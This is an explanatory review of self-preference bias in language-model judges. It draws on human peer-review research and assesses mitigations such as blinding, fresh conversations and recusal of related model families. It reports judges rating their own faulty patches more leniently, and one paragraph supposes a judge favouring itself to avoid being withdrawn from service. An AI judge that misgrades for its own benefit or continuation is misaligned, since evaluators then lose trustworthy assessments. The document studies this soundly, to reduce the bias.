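The score measures how often the model rated a passing patch above a failing one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.99 when it rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for failing patches, while ratings for passing patches rose less.

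This decline must have depended on the position of the code. A shared blind spot cannot explain it, because the model could tell its good patches from its bad ones in a new conversation, and neither can familiar wording, because the patches were the same. But position alone was not enough to cause the decline. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5 that the researchers had placed in Claude's own turn, its score stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when a model rated code that it had written.

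Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own work in some way. This is consistent with the poor results on recognition tests, because a model could respond to its own code without being able to identify it when asked. Claude might also have treated the code differently because it did not match what Claude would normally write at that point in the conversation. The experiment does not show what happens inside the model, which the researchers leave to future work.

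A judge model's preference for its own output has been compared with two human biases. People often put more resources into a failing project because they started it, and they tend to remember their past choices as better than they were. The behaviour is similar, but the causes may differ. A person may want to avoid admitting a mistake, whereas a model may only be continuing a conversation consistently with its previous turn.

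### Do explicit labels matter?

Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model who wrote a piece of code had little effect on its ratings. They placed code in the user's turn and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing at all. Each model's average ratings in the three cases were typically within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Placing the code in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. The small effect of stated authorship seems to conflict with the finding that all ten judges gave higher scores with the words "your own selection" than with "another language model".

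The studies conflict partly because they describe their results differently. A difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%, so the two label effects could be similar in size. One study called its effect clear after comparing it with zero using thousands of ratings, while the other called its effect weak after comparing it with the larger effect of position.

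The tasks also differed. The explicit labels in the code study applied to ratings of security risk, not correctness, and a judge can look for a security flaw in the code itself. A judge rating the originality of a list of story ingredients has much less evidence to use, so a label may affect its rating more. The smaller effect for research proposals is consistent with this, though proposals differ from story ingredients in many other ways.

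Wording and models may matter too. In the story experiment, judges were told that they had made the selection earlier and for a particular purpose, which may imply a stronger past commitment than a brief note that "you wrote this". That experiment also used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while the most recent OpenAI model in the code study was GPT-5. Testing the same current models with both kinds of label on both kinds of task could show which differences matter. For now, an evaluator should not assume that an authorship label is harmless, or that removing it is enough when the work is still in the judge's own turn.

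### Human motives that judge models may lack

Some causes of bias in peer review have no clear counterpart in a judge model. Citations benefit reviewers' careers, and reviewers may also want to stay on good terms with authors who could later be their reviewers. A judge that starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones cannot return a favour or hold a grudge.

A judge model can respond to the reputations of others, even though it has no professional reputation of its own to protect. The models that Bai and colleagues tested attributed good writing to GPT and Claude, much as a reviewer might expect good work from a famous laboratory.

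Reviewers also get tired, and may read the last paper in a pile less carefully than the first. With a model, an evaluator can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each item. The closest equivalent to fatigue in a model may be the effect of a long prompt. In the models that Davidson and colleagues examined most closely, a tendency to pick the first or last answer grew stronger as the answers became longer.

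It is less clear whether a judge model would respond to a personal stake if it had one. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people protecting their interests, so a model might act as though it had interests too. No judge in the experiments described in this section was told that its verdict would have consequences for it. A researcher could test this by telling the judge in some trials that the lowest-ranked model will be withdrawn from service, then checking whether the judge favours its own output more in those trials. The message could not reveal which answer was the judge's own, because an authorship label can change the scores by itself.

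## Hiding the author from the judge

Blinding human reviewers reduces the advantage that famous authors and authors from wealthy countries have in peer review. An evaluator can go further with a judge model, because in a new conversation the model has no memory of having written the answer. But hiding the author does not stop a reviewer or a model from favouring content it agrees with.

### What blinding does for human reviewers

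The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly split their reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. Nearly all of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) estimated each paper's quality from the blinded reviewers' scores, then measured how much seeing names and affiliations changed the other reviewers' scores. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive score, a famous author would raise that chance to about 41% and a top company to about 47%.

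Some of this advantage may be deserved. Blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so the quality estimate was rough, and the analysis may have attributed to fame some quality that the estimate missed. Reviewers who saw names also bid to review 22% fewer papers and slightly favoured top institutions in their bids. Shah (2023) notes in *The role of author identities in peer review* that other researchers have raised concerns about the trial's design and methods.

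*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single paper, so it did not have to estimate quality. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher, and both also worked on the experiment. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review it. The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation without an author's name and then saw a manuscript with one name or none. Among them, 65% of those who saw Inoua's name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. This is strong evidence that names matter, but one paper and one very famous author cannot show how large the effect usually is.

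The largest of the three trials took place at the journal *Functional Ecology*, which randomly assigned 3,739 submissions to blinded or unblinded review between 2019 and 2022 and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, papers from countries with high human development or good English did much better than others when reviewers knew who the authors were, but the two groups did about equally well when reviewers did not know. Blinding did not change the gap between men and women. The journal's editors still saw the authors' names. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) found signs of bias in the editors' decisions after controlling for reviewer bias and paper quality.

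Not every study finds a large effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* found little sign that scientists favoured particular countries or institutions. Review is also so noisy that a different result after blinding does not prove bias. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, 530 conference submissions were reviewed both ways, and the two lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, partly because of that noise.

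### How often reviewers guess the author

Removing names does not always hide the author. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences to name an author if they thought they knew one. Depending on the conference, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. When reviewers guessed, they were right 72% to 85% of the time. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were not clearly more accurate. Each paper had several reviewers, so the share of papers with at least one correct guess was higher, at 25%, 50% and 44% for the three conferences.

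Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, reports that about 60% of reviewers at *Functional Ecology* knew or suspected who the authors were, and that 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Reviewers relied on clues such as the study site, the species and the references. Blinding still reduced the bias, perhaps because the other reviewers didn't know or suspect who the authors were, and because a suspicion has less influence than a printed name.

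Reviewers can now ask a language model to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B a paper's title and abstract and a list of five researchers in the same area, one of whom had written the paper. The model picked the right one 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty human researchers scored 11%, worse than guessing, so the comparison between people and the model means little. Gloire and Mitra believe the model recognises how researchers choose and frame problems, but an abstract also contains some of its author's writing style, which the model could have used.

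These trials concern prestige and identity, which are only part of own-work bias. Reviewers of a blinded paper can still see their own names in its reference list, and Stelmakh's study found citation bias at two double-blind conferences. A journal could hide the references too, but reviewers need them to judge whether a paper is original.

### Four steps for a judge model

An evaluator can hide a model's authorship in four steps, each of which acts on a different cause of bias.

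The evaluator starts by removing names and authorship phrases, so that the judge cannot respond to a label. Names may appear in file names, commit messages or the answer itself, for example when a chatbot mentions its developer. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested the effect of such names by having ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's texts under true labels, false labels and no labels. The preference for Claude's text was 60% under its true name but 18% under the name Gemini. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out that a judge's response to real model names mixes self-preference with the models' reputations, but removing the names deals with both.

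A neutral label such as "Response A" is better than "author unknown". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges most favoured work labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and least favoured an unknown author's. Another model that later combines the verdicts or writes the final report should not see the names either, since it is in much the same position as the editors at *Functional Ecology*. Hiding names can also help when several models debate a question. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes anonymising their responses so that no model defers to another's answer, or sticks to its own, because of who gave it.

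Blinding can make conflicts of interest harder to detect in peer review, a common concern in Shah's survey at a computer science conference. AI evaluations do not have this problem, because the software can record which model wrote each answer without showing the judge.

The second step is to judge every item in a fresh conversation. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested were more lenient towards their own faulty code when it appeared in an earlier turn, and a fresh conversation removes that effect. The evaluator sends the judge only the task, any source material, the answer and the grading instructions, all in the user's turn, and switches off any memory shared between conversations. A coding agent can review its own work this way if the software passes the finished change to a new conversation.

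An author cannot forget writing a paper, but a model in a new conversation has no record of what it wrote. It still has the same training, so it may find the same wording familiar and make the same mistakes. A new conversation also removes useful context, such as an instruction the user gave halfway through the task. The evaluator has to supply that context again but leave out the model's own arguments for its solution.

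For pairwise comparisons, the third step is to run each pair in both orders, so that position bias is not mistaken for self-preference. This does not remove self-preference, because a judge that recognises or agrees with its own answer can choose it in either position.

The evaluator can then average the two results or discard pairs on which the judge changed its verdict. Discarding can remove much of the data. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that three commercial models changed their verdict on more than 45% of pairs. With those pairs excluded, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answers 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a group of other models. But the excluded pairs were probably the closest ones, so excluding them may have raised Claude's figure.

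The last step is to rewrite the answers in a common style, which is meant to remove familiar wording and the clues that let a judge recognise its own text. Only this step of the four changes the work being judged, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### Changing a few words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small changes could stop judges from recognising their own answers. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions about them and briefly explained each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, ran each pair in both orders and dropped those where the judge was inconsistent.

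A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five main judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, and so did four others tested later. The table shows the results for those four. Overall accuracy also includes the questions the judge had answered correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong, before | After the synonym swap | Change in overall accuracy |
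|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.05% |

The improvement was modest, since three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved by almost 7 percentage points on questions it had answered wrongly, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so it must have chosen its own correct answers less often. Overall accuracy also fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, two of the three main judges with a clear harmful preference. The swap may simply make a judge less likely to choose its own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

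Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had simply made the answers worse. They showed the same altered answers to judges that had not written them, and the change affected those judges' choices much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap, and found no detectable difference in quality.

It is less certain that the swap works by preventing recognition. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to claim the answer as its own and its tendency to prefer it were correlated (0.63), but a judge may claim whichever answer it thinks is better. Mistral Small had the largest improvement in the table, although it rarely recognized its own answers even before the swap and its recognition accuracy fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%. Synonyms may also make the text less predictable to the judge, which would reduce any preference for familiar wording.

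Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own answers. In a real comparison, that would mean treating one model's answers differently from the other models'. They did not test altering both answers, which most evaluators would need to do.

### Why the preference returns

Changing two words can reduce self-preference, but Mahbub and Feng found that a full paraphrase increased it. To remove differences in style, they had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judge also became more likely to identify the original answer as its own.

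Some researchers argue that even when the author is hidden, the judge can still tell the answers apart by whether it agrees with them. Suppose the judge chose option B because it misread the passage, and the other model correctly chose C. When the judge grades the two answers, it probably misreads the passage again and votes for B. Paraphrasing can't hide this difference, because removing B would change the answer itself. Blinded reviewers are in a similar position when a paper supports their own school of thought.

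A judge's agreement with an answer explains why its preference can survive paraphrasing, but it less easily explains why paraphrasing would increase that preference. The judge may have weakened the other model's argument while rewriting it because it disagreed with the position. The human check of answer quality focused on the synonym swap, so it does not rule this out.

Another experiment suggests that agreement is not the whole explanation. Mahbub and Feng had judges write a reason for the other model's option, and used the other model's reasoning to support the judge's option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, which they had originally rejected, when it came with their own explanation. They may have recognised or preferred their own style, but they may also have written a better argument for the correct option than the other model had, so this result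 does not isolate the effect of style.

A judge that votes for an answer because it agrees with it may be making a mistake rather than favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched-answer control to the same reading task. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B voted for their own wrong answers about 30% and 34% of the time, but they voted for other models' wrong answers 7 and 8 percentage points more often. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own, by 6.5 points. The evaluator would therefore need to replace the first two judges with one that understands the passages better, since better blinding would not solve the problem.

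### Putting both answers into one style

*Beyond the Surface*, which comes from a different team than the earlier study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, tested rewriting on general user requests that have no single correct answer. The researchers used the majority vote of three other models as a "gold judgment" and defined a score, called DBG, as

$$\text{DBG} = \text{judge's win rate for its own answers} - \text{gold win rate for those answers}$$

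For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, while the gold win rate was 54.5%. Qwen's DBG was therefore −2.2 percentage points, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Comparing the two models' judgments alone might have suggested that Qwen was biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of cases. The gold judgment agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 requests, so it is a useful approximation rather than ground truth.

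To test the effect of style, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers to be either "attractive" or humorous. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test because it might have favoured its own rewriting.

| Judge | New style | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
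| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

DBG fell for all four judges but did not reach zero. The drop for Qwen2.5-72B was equivalent to only about 4 of the 500 requests in the sample.

The large drop for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret, because DBG does not separate self-preference from guessing. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the gold win rate is 30%, its DBG is 20 points, even though it has no preference. If rewriting then brings the answers closer in quality and the gold win rate rises to 40%, DBG falls to 10 points, although the judge is still guessing. Guessing probably explains why the smallest Qwen model, which seemed to be choosing at random when Roytburg and colleagues tested it, had a DBG of 41.7 points.

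The two rewriting experiments do not directly contradict each other. In one, the judge rewrote only its rival's answer, and in the other, an unrelated model rewrote both answers. The tasks also differed. The reading task had a correct answer that the judge could disagree with, while two helpful replies to a general request may differ mainly in presentation. Rewriting may be more useful for general requests, but nobody seems to have tested both methods on both kinds of task with current models.

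### How rewriting can change the result

If clarity or tone is part of the task, rewriting every answer in the same style hides real differences between the generators that the evaluator wants to measure. For example, a medical rubric may require a tone that suits a worried patient. After rewriting, the judge would be grading the rewriting model's tone instead of the generator's.

A rewriting model can also correct a mistake, introduce one or leave out an important qualification. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked for changes in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the answers before and after rewriting, and found that they largely overlapped. This suggests that the rewritten answers stayed on the same general topic, but the comparison could easily miss a wrong dose or a missing "not".

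Code is easier to check because the evaluator can run it. In a second test, Mahbub and Feng had a separate model restyle programs written by two Llama models and discarded the 2% that no longer produced the same output. When Llama 3.3 70B had written a wrong program and GPT-4o a right one, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 39% of the time before restyling and 50% after. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37%. Some of the other comparisons seem to rest on only a few programs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

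For text, an evaluator can compare how the rewriting affects the judge with how it affects unrelated judges, much as Mahbub and Feng did with synonyms:

$$\text{reduction in self-preference} = \text{fall in judge's votes for its own answers} - \text{fall in other judges' votes for them}$$

Suppose rewriting reduces the judge's votes for its own answers from 60% to 50%, and other judges' votes for the same answers from 52% to 49%. The other judges' 3-point drop suggests that rewriting made those answers slightly worse relative to their rivals. The remaining 7 points are therefore a better estimate than the full 10 of how much self-preference the rewriting removed. If both vote shares fall by 10 points, the rewriting has probably changed the quality of the answers, and the evaluator should grade the originals instead.

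## Keeping judges away from their own and related work

Recusal takes a judge off a piece of work, so it can prevent the biases that remain after hiding the author's name. But it often excludes one of the best available judges, and it works only if someone knows which judges are related to which work.

### Which conflicts the rules for people cover

An editor can often look up most of the conflicts in COPE's guidelines, such as a shared employer or a recent collaboration, which usually produces a co-authored paper. Only the reviewer can know about others, such as having a similar manuscript in preparation.

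Much own-work bias falls outside these ties. Reviewers do not normally have to decline a paper because it cites them or because they belong to the authors' school of thought. In the experiment with endocrine disease proposals, the evaluators closest to a proposal's topic were the harshest, so an editor cannot assume that everyone who works on the same topic will be too kind.

Rules for reviewers also do little to stop a journal from favoring authors with ties to its own university. Inside Higher Ed describes a study by Yaniv Reingewertz and Carmela Lutmar of 1,684 articles in four political science journals. Two of the journals are based at universities, *International Security* at Harvard (with MIT Press as publisher) and *World Politics* at Princeton. If such a journal holds authors with ties to its university to a lower standard, it will publish some of their weaker papers, and those papers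 should receive fewer citations from other researchers.

The citations fit that pattern. Authors who worked at or had a doctorate from one of these universities generally received more citations than other authors. But when they published in their home journal, they received 9 to 19 fewer citations than when they published elsewhere, after allowing for the same difference among unaffiliated authors. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and a home journal may have chosen some papers because they suited its scope. The researchers suggest hiding authors' affiliations from the editor as well as reviewers.

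Even when a panel member recuses themselves, the others may know that they are judging that member's colleague. In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, a study of Swedish grant review, Sandström and Hällsten (2008) found that applicants with a recorded conflict of interest on the panel tended to score higher. A member with a recorded conflict normally leaves the decision to the rest of the panel, so recusal does not seem to have removed the advantage.

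The Swedish Research Council replied in Läkartidningen, a Swedish medical journal, that such a link could exist without nepotism and that finding its cause would take further research. Panels may, for example, recruit leading scientists whose collaborators are also strong. The council also rejected the researchers' proposal that non-scientists lead the process, citing an evaluation of the European Research Council that recommended established scientists as reviewers.

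A judge model in a fresh conversation does not know which other judge stood aside, so this kind of favouritism cannot arise.

### What standing aside costs

Danielle Li's study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts a price on recusal. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the published article, sets out a simple model of a reviewer's advice. A reviewer recommends a proposal if

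$$E(Q \mid \text{what the reviewer can see}) > U - B$$

where *Q* is the proposal's quality, *U* is the value of spending the money elsewhere, and *B* is what the reviewer personally gains if related work receives funding. For unrelated work, *B* is zero. Bias lowers the bar for every related proposal, good or bad. Expertise gives the reviewer a clearer view of *Q*, which helps strong proposals and hurts weak ones. This difference lets a researcher separate the two effects.

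Li had data on almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Applicants whom reviewers cite may be better scientists, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who served four-year terms and had more influence than temporary members. Because researchers often apply with nearly finished work, Li could judge the quality of rejected proposals by the papers that the applicants published on the same topic soon afterwards.

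Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1% in relative terms, for example from 20% to about 20.6%. Raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had about the same effect. But funding decisions also followed quality more closely when a related permanent member was present. Treating these applicants as unrelated, which removes both the bias and the expertise, would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%.

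The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a similar figure, about 3%, for the final article. This loss is small, and the measure may understate the benefits of recusal because it relies largely on later citations, which can favour well-connected fields. Li also warns that a clubby system may discourage newcomers from entering science, which a comparison of existing applicants cannot measure.

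### Judging models from the same family

The equivalent rule for models is that no model judges its own output, output from another model in its family, or output from a model trained on its output. These cases correspond roughly to refereeing your own manuscript, a colleague's, and a former student's.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested the second part in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four families of open-weight models, with two sizes in each, and collected 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, but no judge was given its own answers.

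The obvious measure is how much more often a judge votes for its own family than for the others. By that measure Qwen seemed biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, largely because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

$$\text{family lift} = \text{support from the family's own judge} - \text{average support from the other three judges}$$

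| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The last lift differs from the subtraction because of rounding. All four lifts are statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers human annotators preferred. However, the two annotators gave the same label to only two-thirds of the items, so their preferences are a rough control for quality.

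Familiar wording seems to explain part of the lift. Judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though a common cause could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. The true lift may also be larger than 6.7 points. Judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted these cases as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

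Newer models show something similar. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* covered two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. On average, a judge ranked its own medical answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The second figure combines the judge's own answer with that of the other model in its family.

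The two averages are enough for a rough separation. Let *s* be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, and *f* the number by which it raises its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. One of the seven other judges in the first figure is the sibling, so its favouritism hides *f*/7 of the effect:

$$s - \frac{f}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{s+f}{2} = 1.27$$

If both averages weight every judge and answer equally, the solution is *s* ≈ 1.39 and *f* ≈ 1.16. An evaluator who has GPT-5.6 Terra judge GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, instead of Sol itself, may therefore keep much of the bias, although the average is weak evidence about any particular pair.

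The size of the effect varies considerably between studies. *Play Favorites* found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to themselves and to other models in their families. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, also found a bias related to a judge's lineage in grading German medical answers, although the judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians did with each other. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, the odds of a higher rating for an answer from the judge's own family were 1.66 times as high for Gemini and 1.23 times as high for GPT-5. They were 0.79 times as high for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, which means it tended to rate its own family lower. Żatuchin found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's writing, but one pair of models is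 too few to rule out family bias.

A ban on whole families will therefore exclude some judges that would have been fair, but unlike a test for favouritism, it also reduces the risk that a judge will miss the same errors as the model it grades. As *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out, a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because neither model can recognise a certain kind of error. A judge from another family is more likely to catch that error, whether or not the GPT judge favours its own family.

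### Judging models trained on the judge's output

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. The new model, called the student, may pick up the stronger model's style, and the stronger model may then favour the student's answers when judging them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, gave this effect its name.

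The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included other models' answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

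The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its teacher with its average win rate under both teachers in the pair:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{win rate under own teacher} - \text{average under both teachers}}{\text{average under both teachers}}$$

The score is the mean excess of the two students. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%, since 60 is 20% more than 50. The researchers found a score of 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were equally good, that score would mean each got about 62% of the wins from its own teacher and 38% from the other.

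The matching score for Qwen students was 27.9%, and pairs of Llama and Gemini students scored 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were only −0.1% and 1.7%. These two judges may have been fair to both students, or they may prefer the same style. If they do, each would favour the other's student as much as its own, and a score based on their disagreement would not detect this bias.

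The researchers tested how the effect varies with the judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training data, but only with Mistral students and with judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
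| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling for a recusal rule, because judges favoured a student's student almost as much as a direct student. An evaluator who checks only a model's direct teacher would miss this bias. The low score in the last row could mean that the older models have different preferences, but they were also weaker judges. A judge that often guesses gives both students about half of the wins, which pushes the score towards zero.

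The score fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' choices between pairs of answers instead of imitating the large models' own answers. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, and larger in writing and programming.

Recognition is unlikely to be the cause, since the judges could not reliably identify their students' answers. The cause is probably style and layout. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove style cues cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Even the lower score would mean a split of about 54.5% to 45.5% between two equally good students.

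### A small assignment

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank eight models from four families. Each family (A, B, C and D) has a large model, such as A1, and a small one, such as A2. All eight can also act as judges.

If judges score one answer at a time, there are 64 combinations of judge and generator. Barring models from judging their own answers leaves 56, and also barring them from judging others in their family leaves 48, so each generator still has six possible judges. Pairwise comparison is more restrictive, because a judge must be unrelated to the generators of both answers.

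| Comparison | Barred families | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| A1 against A2 | A | 6 |
| A1 against B1 | A, B | 4 |
| B2 against C1 | B, C | 4 |
| B2 against C1, if B2 learned from A1's answers | A, B, C | 2 (D1 and D2) |

In the last row, a single training link leaves only one family to decide the comparison, and any quirk of that family goes unchecked.

If A1 is the strongest judge, the evaluator must still exclude it from judging 13 of the 28 possible pairs, or 18 if B2 was trained on A1's answers. The evaluator's loss depends on how A1's errors differ from those of its replacement.

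Suppose A1 picks its own answer on 96% of the questions where that answer is better, but also on 24% of those where B1's is better. C1, a weaker judge with no stake in the result, picks the worse answer 18% of the time, whichever model's answer is better. The table shows how many of 100 questions each judge would award to A1.

| Questions A1 really wins | Awarded by A1 | Awarded by C1 |
|---|---|---|
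| 30 | 46 | 37 |
| 45 | 56 | 47 |
| 70 | 74 | 63 |

A1 is at least as accurate as C1 in all three rows. In the middle row it is right on 85% of questions, against 82% for C1, but it still picks the wrong winner because most of its errors favour itself. C1's errors move every result towards 50, so it understates A1's lead in the last row but picks the right winner in every row. Recusal therefore suits ranking models that are close together. For checking individual answers, such as deciding which code to accept, the evaluator may do better with the stronger judge if its bias is small.

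The medical rankings show that recusal can change a real order. A model's average rank over all eight judges includes its own verdict, and its average rank from the other seven is

$$\text{rank from others} = \text{rank from all eight} + \frac{\text{rank bias}}{8}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 and a bias of 2.94 places, so the other judges ranked it at about 4.67 on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average rank of 4.39 and a bias of 0.65 places, so the other judges ranked it at about 4.47. Leaving out each model's ranking of itself would therefore drop Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Sonnet. The evaluator should remove a judge's own answer from the list before the judge ranks it, because a judge that moves its own answer up also moves rivals down.

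Another problem with recusal is that different models end up with different judges. Afrasyab (2026) encountered this problem in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested whether each model noticed that information was missing. All four models then judged all 200 answers.

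After adjusting for each judge's overall leniency, Afrasyab found that judges favoured answers from their own provider, which in this study meant their own answers (p = 0.04). Removing judges' verdicts on their own answers changed which model seemed least likely to give an overconfident answer. But Afrasyab treats the new ranking only as a check, because each model then had a different set of three judges.

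The problem can be large. On a sample of 50 answers, the strictest judge approved 66% and the most lenient 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. If three of four judges grade each of two equally good models, with the strictest judge excluded for the first model and the most lenient for the second, the first would score (84 − 66)/3 = 6 percentage points higher just because of the exclusions. An evaluator can avoid this by correcting for strictness or by using only judges that may grade every model in the comparison.

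### When nobody knows who is related

An editor can look up a reviewer's co-authors, but an evaluator usually cannot find out what a model was trained on, because most developers do not disclose their training data. Li and colleagues found few documented teacher-student pairs. One exception is Vicuna, an early open model whose link to GPT models was public. AlpacaEval, which used a GPT-4 judge, ranked the Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. This is consistent with leakage, but three small models are weak evidence, and the leaderboards differ in other ways.

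Even a model without a known teacher may have learned from other models' text. Li and colleagues varied the share of one teacher's answers in the training data, from 10% upwards. They found that leakage grew with the share and saw no threshold below which it disappeared. If any shared text counted as a conflict, there might be no eligible judges left.

The evaluator therefore has to decide which related models a judge may grade. The leakage scores suggest barring a judge first from grading its own output, its students and their students, and then from grading recent models in its family. An older relative may be an acceptable judge if the alternatives are much weaker, provided the evaluator tests it. A company name is only a rough guide to how closely two models are related, because a model may have learned more from a competitor's answers than from an older model from its own developer.

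Some tests for a hidden relationship do not need the developer's cooperation. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier to identify which of three teacher models a student model had learned from. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An evaluator could use the same approach to look for a judge's style in a new model, but these students were trained entirely on one teacher's answers, and traces in a mixed training set would be fainter. With an open-weight judge, the evaluator can also check whether the judge assigns unusually high probabilities to one model's answers. Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so the evaluator may have to compare their verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did.

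Removing relatives still leaves any preference that all the judges share, such as the general taste for model-written text.

### Which judges developers use

Many current evaluations, such as K-Bench, do not follow the rule. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks. Of the eight judges in the paper's own tests, the two from OpenAI had the largest rank bias.

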